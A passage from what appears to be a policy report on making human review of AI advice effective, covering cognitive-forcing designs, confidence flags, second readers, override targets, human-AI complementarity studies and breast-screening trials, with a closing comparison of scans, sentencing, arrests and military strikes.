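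Green's fourth premise describes real cases, including Detroit's, and the mock-jury result suggests that the software's output can increase the blame on an individual. But abolishing oversight rules wouldn't necessarily shift that blame to leaders, because an agency could still discipline the last employee to handle the file. Green's requirement that leaders justify the purchase in writing is more promising, because it creates a record of what they knew.

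The strongest objection to Green's burden of proof is that unaided human decisions don't face the same test. If the evidence is insufficient, he would usually leave the decision to people, even if they are inaccurate or biased. In his experiment with Chen, lay people made better predictions with the risk model's advice than without it, although they couldn't identify its errors. Green would require an agency to show both that decisions improved and that its staff could oversee the tool. An agency with those results could show only the first.

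An agency that defends a tool by its average results should have to show that decisions improve. If it also promises that staff will catch the tool's mistakes, it should have to test that separately, by planting mistakes in a trial and counting how many staff catch.

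## Which working arrangements make human review effective?

An agency that plants mistakes in a trial can also use it to compare ways of organising its reviewers' work. Some arrangements help people catch more mistakes, but most either take more time or lead reviewers to reject good advice.

### Answering before seeing the advice

One simple change is to hide the system's output until the reviewer has recorded an answer. A reviewer who sees the output first may only look for reasons to accept it, while one who has already reached a different answer has to choose between the two. The reviewer's first answer also provides the independent record that the *Loomis* and Colombian cases lacked.

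Much of the research on this design goes back to *To Trust or to Think* (2021), by Buçinca and colleagues. They showed people photographs of meals and asked them to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrate. A simulated AI that was right 75% of the time suggested what to replace. Some participants saw its suggestion and explanation at once. Others had to answer first, click a button to see the suggestion, or wait 30 seconds for it. Buçinca and colleagues call these three designs "cognitive forcing". The results below show how often 199 participants picked the right ingredient to remove.

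| | No AI | Advice shown at once | Cognitive forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct on all questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Correct when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | – | 64% | 48% |

Forcing people to slow down more than tripled the share of correct answers when the AI was wrong, though people with no AI still did much better on those questions. Overall accuracy hardly changed. The averages imply that accuracy on questions the AI got right fell from roughly 72% to 67%, so people probably rejected some good advice too. Participants also found the forcing designs more complex. The three designs did not differ significantly, so the experiment is stronger evidence for slowing people down in general than for having them answer first.

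The benefit doesn't appear in every experiment. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites one with 373 people in which three forcing designs failed to reduce the influence of biased AI advice about psychiatric patients' risk of violence. Answering first can also make people too reluctant to change their minds. In *AI-augmented decision-making in face matching*, people who had answered first were confident when they rejected wrong advice, but no more confident when they accepted right advice than when they made mistakes.

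That reluctance causes mistakes if the AI is good. In *Deep Learning–Assisted Diagnosis of Middle Ear Diseases in Otoendoscopy*, clinicians diagnosed ear images before seeing the AI's answer, and disagreed with it 499 times. They accepted its answer in 395 of those cases and were right in 96% of them. They rejected it in the other 104 and were right in 32%.

In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (2026), Everett, Bunning and colleagues randomly assigned 70 American physicians to get an AI's opinion on written cases either before or after forming their own. Physicians who saw the AI's opinion first scored 85%. Those who answered first scored 75% before seeing it and 82% afterwards. The three-point difference between the final scores could easily be due to chance (95% confidence interval −1.7 to 7.6). On the final diagnosis and next steps alone, the AI-first group scored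 8.9 points higher (1.1 to 16).

The trial had no planted errors, so it can't show which order protects better against bad advice. It suggests that answering first helps little when the advice is mostly good. Answering first may also take longer. Among physicians who followed the instructions, those who answered first spent 723 seconds on each case, compared with 631 for the AI-first group. Over eight hours of uninterrupted work, that is about 40 cases instead of 46.

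The trial's answer-first design also had a flaw, because physicians pasted their answers into the AI along with the case and the AI often repeated them. In a sample of 58 cases, the AI's list included all three of the physician's diagnoses 48% of the time, compared with 3% when the AI went first, even though Everett and colleagues had instructed it to analyse the case independently. Lopez and colleagues found similar echoing in their simulations. In a safer design, the AI would produce its opinion from the case alone, and the physician would see it only after answering.

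### Warnings about particular cases

A general warning did little to help Skitka's students, but a warning about a particular case could be more useful because reviewers would know where to focus.

*Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* tested this in a randomised trial of 72 physicians trained in AI. Each diagnosed six written cases and could consult ChatGPT-5.1's recommendations, three of which contained planted errors. One group also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on standard medical tests and a traffic light for each recommendation. According to the trial's registry entry, the light's colour depended on three AI models' average confidence in the recommendation. It was red if the average was below ChatGPT's usual accuracy, orange if it was higher but below 100%, and green if it was 100%.

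Physicians who saw these cues scored 7.6 percentage points higher (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). That average combines cases with right and wrong advice, so it doesn't show how much of the gain came from rejecting errors, or whether the cues made physicians less likely to follow good advice.

The difference matters because far more recommendations would be right than wrong in a hospital. The table shows two ways the same trial result could arise, and what each would mean in a hospital where 95% of recommendations are right.

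| Invented split of the 7.6-point gain | Effect on wrong advice | Effect on right advice | Average effect in the hospital |
|---|---|---|---|
| The lights only help | +15.2 points | 0 | +0.8 points |
| The lights also cause needless doubt | +19.2 points | −4 points | −2.8 points |

The lights may also work less well on natural errors. Researchers had inserted the mistakes, and other models can probably spot an inserted mistake more easily than one they would make themselves. GPT-5.1, one of the three models rating the recommendations, had also supplied them.

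Relying on one model's stated confidence would be even riskier. Vardi and Sedoc (2026), in *Epistemic Warrant for LLM Recommendations*, note that models are often overconfident and may reverse a confident recommendation when asked again. Vague hedging doesn't solve this. *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026) describes research in which hedged wording made people accept less advice without making them more accurate. It also cites evidence that people respond more to the accuracy they have seen from a system than to its stated confidence, which is a reason to tell reviewers how past cases turned out.

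### Explanations that people can check

An explanation is most useful when checking it takes less work than solving the problem. Suppose software advises against a drug because of a patient's kidney test. The doctor can look up the result in seconds. If the software gives three fluent paragraphs on why the patient's tiredness points to depression, the doctor would have to make the diagnosis again to check them properly.

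*Explanations can reduce overreliance on AI systems during decision-making* argues that people choose strategically whether to engage with an explanation. In five experiments with 731 people, explanations reduced overreliance only when checking took less effort than doing the task alone, according to *AI Watchdog*.

Other explanations may only reassure people. In *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling* (2026), explanations drew people's eyes away from the shift plan they were supposed to assess, but didn't change how many suggestions they accepted. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), explanations made people more confident, but no more accurate than they were with the AI's prediction alone.

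The format of the advice can matter more than whether it includes reasons. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, physicians reading radiology cases followed a chatbot's wrong diagnosis 25–31% of the time when it gave a standard answer and about 30% of the time when it reasoned step by step. When it gave a ranked list of possible diagnoses, they followed its wrong first choice 63–80% of the time. The FDA's 2022 guidance, however, favoured lists over single answers.

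Giving reviewers the underlying evidence looks more promising. In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) asked 208 people recruited online to assess an AI's verdicts on eight factual claims, half of which it had judged wrongly. For each claim, participants could use the verdict or ask for more research, and all of them could open two source documents on the same screen. One group also got an explanation of the verdict, another got an explanation of the AI's uncertainty, and the third got neither.

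Participants used 73% of the right verdicts and 36% of the wrong ones. The explanations did not significantly change either figure, but they reduced checking. Of the people given no explanation, 83% opened every document, compared with 55% and 57% in the two groups given one.

Putting the documents on the same screen probably helped. Only three of the 208 people opened none, whereas Warren and colleagues cite studies in which people followed links to sources only 10–28% of the time. But every group had the documents, so we can't tell from the experiment how much the documents improved decisions. Evidence can also mislead, as the dermatology physicians found when a citation seemed to support a wrong answer. Participants were also sometimes too cautious, asking for more research on 27% of the verdicts that were right.

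### An independent second reviewer

A second reviewer helps only by catching errors that the first one missed. The chance that an error gets past both is:

$$P(\text{both miss}) = P(\text{first misses}) \times P(\text{second misses} \mid \text{first missed})$$

Suppose a system makes 1,000 errors and each reviewer, working alone, would miss 20% of them. The first reviewer misses 200. A second reviewer who works independently catches 160 of those, leaving 40. A second reviewer who sees the first's approval and goes along with it 80% of the time catches only 40, leaving 160, though the agency pays for a second reviewer either way.

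In *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* (Sossavi, Tardy and colleagues, 2026), four radiologists read mammograms after seeing the marks of a first reader, either an AI or another radiologist.

| First reader's result | What the second reader did |
|---|---|
| Missed a cancer (52 readings) | Missed it too in 32 (62%) |
| Found a cancer (316 readings) | Dismissed it in 13 (4%) |
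| Raised a false alarm (394 readings) | Cleared it in 193 (49%) |
| Correctly found nothing (998 readings) | Raised a false alarm in 55 (6%) |

If the two readers' misses had been unrelated, the first two percentages would have been about the same. Instead, the second reader was about 15 times as likely to miss a cancer that the first had missed. Some of these cancers were probably hard for anyone to see. No second readers in the study worked without the marks, so it can't show how much of the difference came from seeing them. The second reading found 20 extra cancers but lost 13, a net gain of seven. It was more useful for clearing false alarms.

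Sossavi and colleagues found that second readers made better decisions when they were told whether the marks came from an AI or a radiologist. The second readers also corrected the AI's errors more readily than a colleague's. Workplaces that can't hide the first result from the second reader should at least disclose its source.

A second reviewer who can't see the first result can still repeat its error if both reviewers rely on the same bad information. A second officer using the same outdated database would not have caught the Minab error. *Evaluating Artificial Intelligence as a First-Pass Reader in Fundus Photograph Screening* makes the same point about eye screening, where further human review can correct the AI's errors only if the human readers don't make the same ones.

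*Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening* describes an arrangement in which the first readers worked more independently of the AI. Two people read every mammogram without seeing the AI's result, and a third settled disagreements. If this process ended in a decision not to recall a woman but the AI would have recalled her, two or three senior readers re-examined her mammogram with the AI's marks visible. The AI could point out a possible miss without influencing the original readings.

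Independent reviewers also produce more disagreements. If two reviewers each independently reject 5% of good recommendations by mistake, and one objection is enough to stop a case, they stop 9.75% of the good ones. Someone then has to spend time settling those cases.

### Planted errors and limits on caseload

Researchers often plant errors to measure how many people catch, as Qazi and colleagues did. The case for also planting them in everyday work, to keep reviewers alert, rests mainly on an analogy with airport security. Software at airports inserts pictures of weapons into X-ray images of real bags and tells screeners afterwards that it was a test. These tests give screeners practice with a rare event and show managers how often screeners notice it. In a 2008 laboratory study, Bahner, Hüper and Manzey found that people who had experienced an aid's failures during training later checked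 it more thoroughly, though still not completely.

Hospitals and courts would have to remove each planted error before anyone acted on it. They would also have to plant many errors to measure a reviewer's catch rate precisely. If a reviewer catches 12 of 20, the estimated rate is 60%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 36% to 81%. At two planted errors per 100 cases, a reviewer would have to check 1,000 cases to encounter even those 20. Pooling results across a department would give a better estimate sooner, though it wouldn't identify the weaker reviewers.

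A caseload limit protects the time reviewers need for checking, which can run short, as the arithmetic on military targets showed. Other fields already set such limits. EU rules normally restrict airport X-ray screeners to 20 minutes of continuous viewing, and US rules allow laboratory staff who look for abnormal cells to examine at most 100 slides in 24 hours. These examples show that limits are workable, but they are only analogies for the review of AI advice. Limits also require more staff or a longer queue. The physicians in Everett and colleagues' trial spent 10 to 12 minutes on a case, so a clinic that has its doctors review 20 cases an hour shouldn't expect the same kind of review.

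### Override logs and targets

Recording why people override a system can reveal its faults, for example when nurses repeatedly dismiss sepsis warnings after the same operation. But giving a reason can become a formality, as it was for Kentucky's bail judges. Requiring a supervisor to approve overrides, as Allegheny County sometimes did, doesn't necessarily prevent good ones, but the county's experience doesn't show that it improves them.

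Asking reviewers for reasons only when they disagree with the AI makes agreeing the easier choice. An agency could reduce this problem by also asking for reasons in a random sample of cases where they agree.

Managers can easily count overrides, but a target for overrides is easy to game. Suppose a system gives the right yes-or-no answer in 90 of 100 cases and managers expect reviewers to override 10% of its answers.

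| Invented reviewer | Wrong answers corrected | Right answers spoiled | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reads every case | 6 | 4 | 92% |
| Picks ten cases at random | 1 | 9 | 82% |

Reviewers can meet a minimum target for overrides by rejecting correct advice. Such mistakes are common, and about two-thirds of the overrides in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* rejected correct advice. A limit on overrides, such as naviHealth's 1% target, creates the opposite problem, because reviewers can meet it by accepting wrong advice.

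An override rate is more useful as a warning than as a target. If it falls from 8% to 1% just after the caseload doubles, managers should find out whether reviewers have stopped reading the files, but they shouldn't reward anyone for bringing the rate back up.

### A checklist for reviewers' work

In the table, "moderate" means at least one randomised experiment with wrong advice or wrong prior decisions supports the arrangement. "Limited" means the support is indirect or comes from an analysis planned after the results were in. "Strong" would require repeated trials in real workplaces, which none of these arrangements has. The table omits caseload limits, planted errors in everyday work and override logs because the case for them rests mostly on analogy or on their use elsewhere.

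| Arrangement | Evidence | Main reservation |
|---|---|---|
| Before adopting a system, plant errors in a trial and count both the errors caught and the good advice rejected | Moderate, as a way to measure review | People may behave differently in everyday work |
| Where mistakes are costly, have reviewers answer before they see the advice | Moderate, with mixed results | Takes longer and may waste good advice |
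| Have the AI form its opinion without seeing the reviewer's answer | Limited | Nobody in the Everett trial tested this fix |
| Flag doubtful cases individually, using more than the model's own stated confidence | Moderate, from one trial with physicians | May cause needless doubt about right advice |
| Give explanations that take less effort to check than the task itself | Moderate | Many decisions have no quick check |
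| Put source documents on the same screen as the advice | Limited | A convincing source can support a wrong answer |
| Hide the first reviewer's result from the second | Moderate, from the face-matching labels experiment | Doesn't help if both use the same bad information |

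## When does a person with AI do worse than AI alone?

When a person overrules a system on a yes-or-no question, they either correct a wrong answer or spoil a right one, so their overrides improve accuracy only if the system was wrong in more than half of them. Suppose software is right in 950 of 1,000 cases and a reviewer overrides it 60 times. To improve on the software, the reviewer has to correct at least 31 of its 50 mistakes. Correcting exactly 31 would mean spoiling 29 right answers, for a net gain of two cases. Better software makes this harder, because it leaves fewer mistakes to find. Most of the mid-Atlantic bail judges failed a similar test.

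### Better than the person, worse than the better of the two

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, pooled 106 experiments that had each measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. They expressed the results as Hedges' g, which is roughly

$$g = \frac{\text{average score of the combination} - \text{average score of the comparison}}{\text{standard deviation of scores}}$$

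People with AI did much better than people alone (g = 0.64). The table compares people with AI to either the person alone or the AI alone, whichever did better in the same experiment.

| Experiments | g | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| All | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 |
| Decision tasks | −0.27 | −0.44 to −0.10 |
| Creation tasks | +0.19 | −0.09 to 0.48 |
| Person stronger alone | +0.46 | 0.28 to 0.66 |
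| AI stronger alone | −0.54 | −0.71 to −0.37 |

In one experiment, adding a person to the AI lowered accuracy on a task where the AI was stronger and raised it on a task where people were stronger. In spotting fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 55% of the time, the AI alone 73% and the two together 69%. In classifying birds, people alone were right 81% of the time, the AI again 73% and the two together 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust themselves.

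The gain in creation tasks, such as writing or making images, could be due to chance, but the difference between creation and decision tasks probably isn't. The advisory rules in this report mostly concern decisions. The comparison also slightly disadvantages the combinations, because the researchers knew whether the person or the AI had done better, while a hospital has to choose in advance.

The experiments date from January 2020 to June 2023, and most of the AI was not generative. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) used AI agents to find and code 420 newer papers, all on generative AI. It also found that people with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.53) but worse than whichever did better alone, the person or the AI (g = −0.35, 95% confidence interval −0.52 to −0.18).

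Only 171 of the 1,955 comparisons in the update included AI working alone. Most of this research can therefore show that AI helps people, but not whether a person with AI does better than AI alone.

### Doctors and diagnostic systems

In late 2023 Goh and colleagues gave 50 American physicians an hour to work through up to six written cases. Those with GPT-4 had a median score of 76%, against 74% for those with conventional references. GPT-4 alone scored 92%. The researchers had refined its prompt, whereas the physicians wrote their own, so some of the gap between GPT-4 alone and the physicians using it may reflect skill at using a chatbot.

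Later trials found more benefit from giving physicians AI. *AI Consilium* (Bokov, Panin and colleagues, 2026) describes one in which GPT-4 improved physicians' decisions about managing patients, and the 2026 trial that gave physicians an AI's opinion before or after they formed their own. AI helped physicians in both, but neither trial showed that physicians with AI did better than AI alone.

Microsoft's study in *Science* in October 2026 found a far larger gap between doctors and software. *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (2025) describes the test, in which the doctor or system must ask for each piece of information or test result from a published case and gives a diagnosis when ready. According to EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026), Microsoft's MAI-DxO got 83% of 304 very hard cases right. Physicians got 36% with textbooks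 and online references and 22% without. On more typical emergency cases, the system scored 80% and physicians 47%.

These figures compare the system with individual physicians working without it, so they don't show how well physicians would do with its help, or how often they would reject its correct answers. References alone added 14 points to the physicians' score on the hard cases. MAI-DxO would probably add much more, but it's unclear whether their score would reach 83%.

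The simulation also left out specialist teams, treatment and what happened to patients afterwards. Text-based tests omit images, sounds and nonverbal cues, as Michigan Public's *In real-world test, an AI model did better than doctors at diagnosing* (2026) notes of a similar comparison. For example, a doctor may notice that a patient is frightened of someone in the room, but a written case will include this only if somebody else noticed it first. Microsoft plans a hospital study in Boston, but that too will compare the system's assessments with physicians' independent ones.

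### Splitting the cases

If people overrule the AI on some cases it got right, one alternative is to let the AI decide some cases alone and have people decide the rest, perhaps without seeing its answer.

Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, tested the case for this with 227 professional radiologists reading chest X-rays. The AI's predictions were more accurate than 78% of the radiologists, yet seeing them didn't improve the radiologists' accuracy on average. The patient's clinical history, which the AI lacked, did. ("Accurate" here means close to the combined opinion of five experienced specialists, because most chest conditions have no definitive test.)

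The radiologists didn't ignore the AI. Its predictions helped when they were confident and hurt when they were uncertain. To find out why, Agarwal and colleagues fitted a model of how people combine evidence:

$$\text{final log-odds} = d \times \text{own log-odds} + b \times \text{evidence from the AI}$$

Log-odds are the logarithm of the chance of disease divided by the chance of no disease. A perfect reasoner would have $b = d = 1$ and count only what the AI added to the radiologist's own reading. The estimates were $b = 0.26$ and $d = 0.88$. With $b$ at 0.26, AI evidence that should move a radiologist from 50% to 90% would move them to only about 64%.

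AI advice does harm when a radiologist treats it as independent evidence, even though it is based on the same X-ray. Suppose a condition affects 5% of patients, and a radiologist puts one patient's chance of having it at 40%, while the AI's estimate is 25%. Because 25% is well above 5%, the radiologist may take it as further evidence of disease and raise their own estimate. But the AI's figure comes from the same image and is lower than the radiologist's, which is probably a reason to lower the estimate. Giving the AI too little weight can't do harm by itself, because the radiologist's estimate still moves in the right direction, only not far enough.

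Agarwal and colleagues conclude that most cases should go to either the radiologist or the AI alone, and few to a radiologist using AI. Training might change that if it taught people to combine the evidence properly, but experience may not be enough. *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (2026), a study of software that flags blood clots in the lungs, found that radiologists still differed widely in how they used the flags after years of practice.

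The gain from splitting cases between AI and radiologists may also be small. *OmniMechanism Design for Human-AI Collaboration with Impressionable Minds* (2026) reanalysed part of the X-ray data with a policy that assigned each case to the AI, a radiologist or both. When radiologists' time was counted as free, the policy gained 0.025 on a scale where a perfect diagnosis scores 1. When the assumed cost of their time was high enough, the policy sent every case to the AI.

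### Setting a confidence threshold

The usual way to split cases is by the AI's confidence. The invented figures below cover 1,000 cases.

| AI's confidence | Cases | AI's errors | Person's errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% or more | 600 | 3 | 20 |
| 90% to 99% | 250 | 14 | 12 |
| Below 90% | 150 | 28 | 18 |
| Total | 1,000 | 45 | 50 |

The AI is slightly better overall, but the person is better on the 400 cases where the AI is less sure. If the AI decides only the cases in the top row and the person decides the rest, the total falls to 33 errors (3 + 12 + 18). Lowering the confidence threshold to 90% raises the total to 35 errors but leaves the person 150 cases instead of 400. A clinic with a six-month queue might accept two more errors in exchange for fewer cases to review, but a clinic looking for cancer might not.

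The arrangement depends on the AI being less confident in the cases it is more likely to get wrong. If ten of its errors moved from the bottom row to the top, nobody would check them. The person must also do as well on a day of only difficult cases as on a normal mixture, which is an assumption built into the table.

### Breast screening in Sweden and Germany

European programmes commonly have two radiologists read every mammogram. In Sweden's randomised MASAI trial, software scored each mammogram from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those scoring 1 to 9, and two read those scoring 10, according to *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading*. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* notes that radiologists also saw the software's advice.

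The trial's early safety analysis, described in *Augmentation or erosion?*, did not establish whether detection had risen. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening* reports later results: 6.4 cancers found per 1,000 women, against 5.0 with standard reading, and 44% less reading work. Cancers that appeared between screenings were 12% less common. This is good evidence that the new arrangement was no worse on this measure, but it doesn't establish that it was better.

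In the MASAI trial, AI replaced only the second reading, so a person still read every mammogram. On past mammograms, the version of the software used in the trial gave its top score of 10 to 87.1% of the cancers that screening had detected. If the software had cleared everything below 10 by itself, no person would have read the mammograms showing about one in eight of those cancers. A newer version gave 93.5% the top score, so a programme needs to recheck its threshold whenever the supplier updates the software.

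Germany's PRAIM study tested a different division of work among 461,818 women. The software tagged clearly unsuspicious mammograms as normal and, as a "safety net", alerted radiologists who had cleared a mammogram it rated highly suspicious. In *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*, Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues (2025) found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.7 without, an increase of 17.6% (95% confidence interval 5.7% to 30.8%). Slightly fewer women in the AI group had to return for tests. Radiologists chose when to use the software, so the researchers had to adjust statistically for differences between the groups. Some of the researchers worked for the software's maker, Vara.

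People still read the 262,055 mammograms tagged as normal, and those readings led to 45 cancer diagnoses. For every 100,000 women screened, that is about ten cancers and 1,200 hours of reading, or 120 hours per cancer, assuming two readings of each tagged mammogram at the study's average of 39 seconds per reading. Eisemann and colleagues modelled screening without these readings and found that detection would still have been 16.7% higher than without AI, and recalls 15% lower.

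The tags may also have made readers less careful. Among mammograms tagged as normal, the AI group had 13 cancer diagnoses per 100,000, compared with 23 in the control group, whose readers couldn't see the tags. The evidence is weak because there were so few cancers and no randomisation, but it suggests that a human check on an AI's all-clear can be less useful than it appears.

### Reasons that don't rest on accuracy

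Vaccaro and colleagues accept that legal, ethical or safety reasons may rule out full automation. In those cases, pairing a person with AI can be worthwhile if it works better than the person alone, even if it works worse than the AI alone.

Someone sent to jail is owed reasons they can understand and respond to, but judges don't always give much explanation. In Kentucky, a judge could reject a bail recommendation with just the words "flight risk", while the state's checklist assigned points to each fact it used. Simple software may therefore provide a clearer explanation than a judge does. Chatbots' explanations are harder to trust because, as Bokov and colleagues point out, their written reasoning can be a rationalisation of an answer reached some other way.

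People should also be able to contest a decision before someone with the power to change it. This arguably requires a person only on appeal, and British law now takes roughly that approach. But appeals protect only the people who use them. The complaint in the nH Predict lawsuit put the share of patients who appealed at about 0.2%.

One argument for requiring human judgment in punishment and killing is legitimacy. On this view, a criminal sentence expresses a community's condemnation of what someone did, so a person has to stand behind it. Killing likewise requires someone to recognise what is being taken and answer for taking it. One objection is that the dead gain nothing from having been killed by a human. If a machine would kill fewer civilians, insisting on a person's judgment means more civilians die. And an officer who approves a named target in 20 seconds gives very little of that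 recognition.

The last reason is that software may fail in conditions it wasn't tested in, such as when a hospital changes its scanner or an enemy feeds it false data. One program can also repeat the same mistake in thousands of cases, whereas the mistakes of many radiologists would vary. This reason is partly about accuracy, but accuracy that nobody has measured yet. A person can make up for such failures only if they have other information to check the software against, and the Patriot crews had very little.

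### A scan, a sentence, an arrest and a strike

Accuracy should matter most in reading mammograms. Patients may want a person to explain the result, but that person needn't have read the image. A right to contest the result does little, since a woman who is wrongly given the all-clear is unlikely to challenge it. Robustness still matters, but spot checks protect it less than they seem to. Reading a random 2% of the mammograms tagged normal in PRAIM would have meant about 5,200 examinations and, at the observed rate, would have found roughly one cancer. A programme that let software clear women would also have to track the cancers that appeared later.

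Sentencing is nearly the opposite of reading a scan. No later event shows that four years was right and six was wrong, and a more accurate risk score helps with only part of the decision. The defendant's claim to be given reasons and the need for someone to take responsibility for the punishment matter much more than they do with a scan.

An arrest depends on a factual question, whether the suspect committed the crime, so accuracy matters a great deal. But the decisive evidence is often outside the images that the facial recognition software compares, such as the time of Jason Vernau's bank transaction. A suspect can usually contest a match only after police have acted on it, and Christopher Gatlin spent 16 months in jail. That is a reason to require independent evidence before an arrest, not just a second comparison of the same two faces.

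With a strike, the person affected can't appeal and an enemy is trying to fool the system, so legitimacy and robustness both matter a lot. But they matter more for some uses of force than others. Requiring approval for each shot at incoming missiles could get a ship's crew killed, and destroying a missile raises no question about the dignity of the target, if the system has identified it correctly. A list of people to bomb raises all of these objections, and there is usually more time to consider them.
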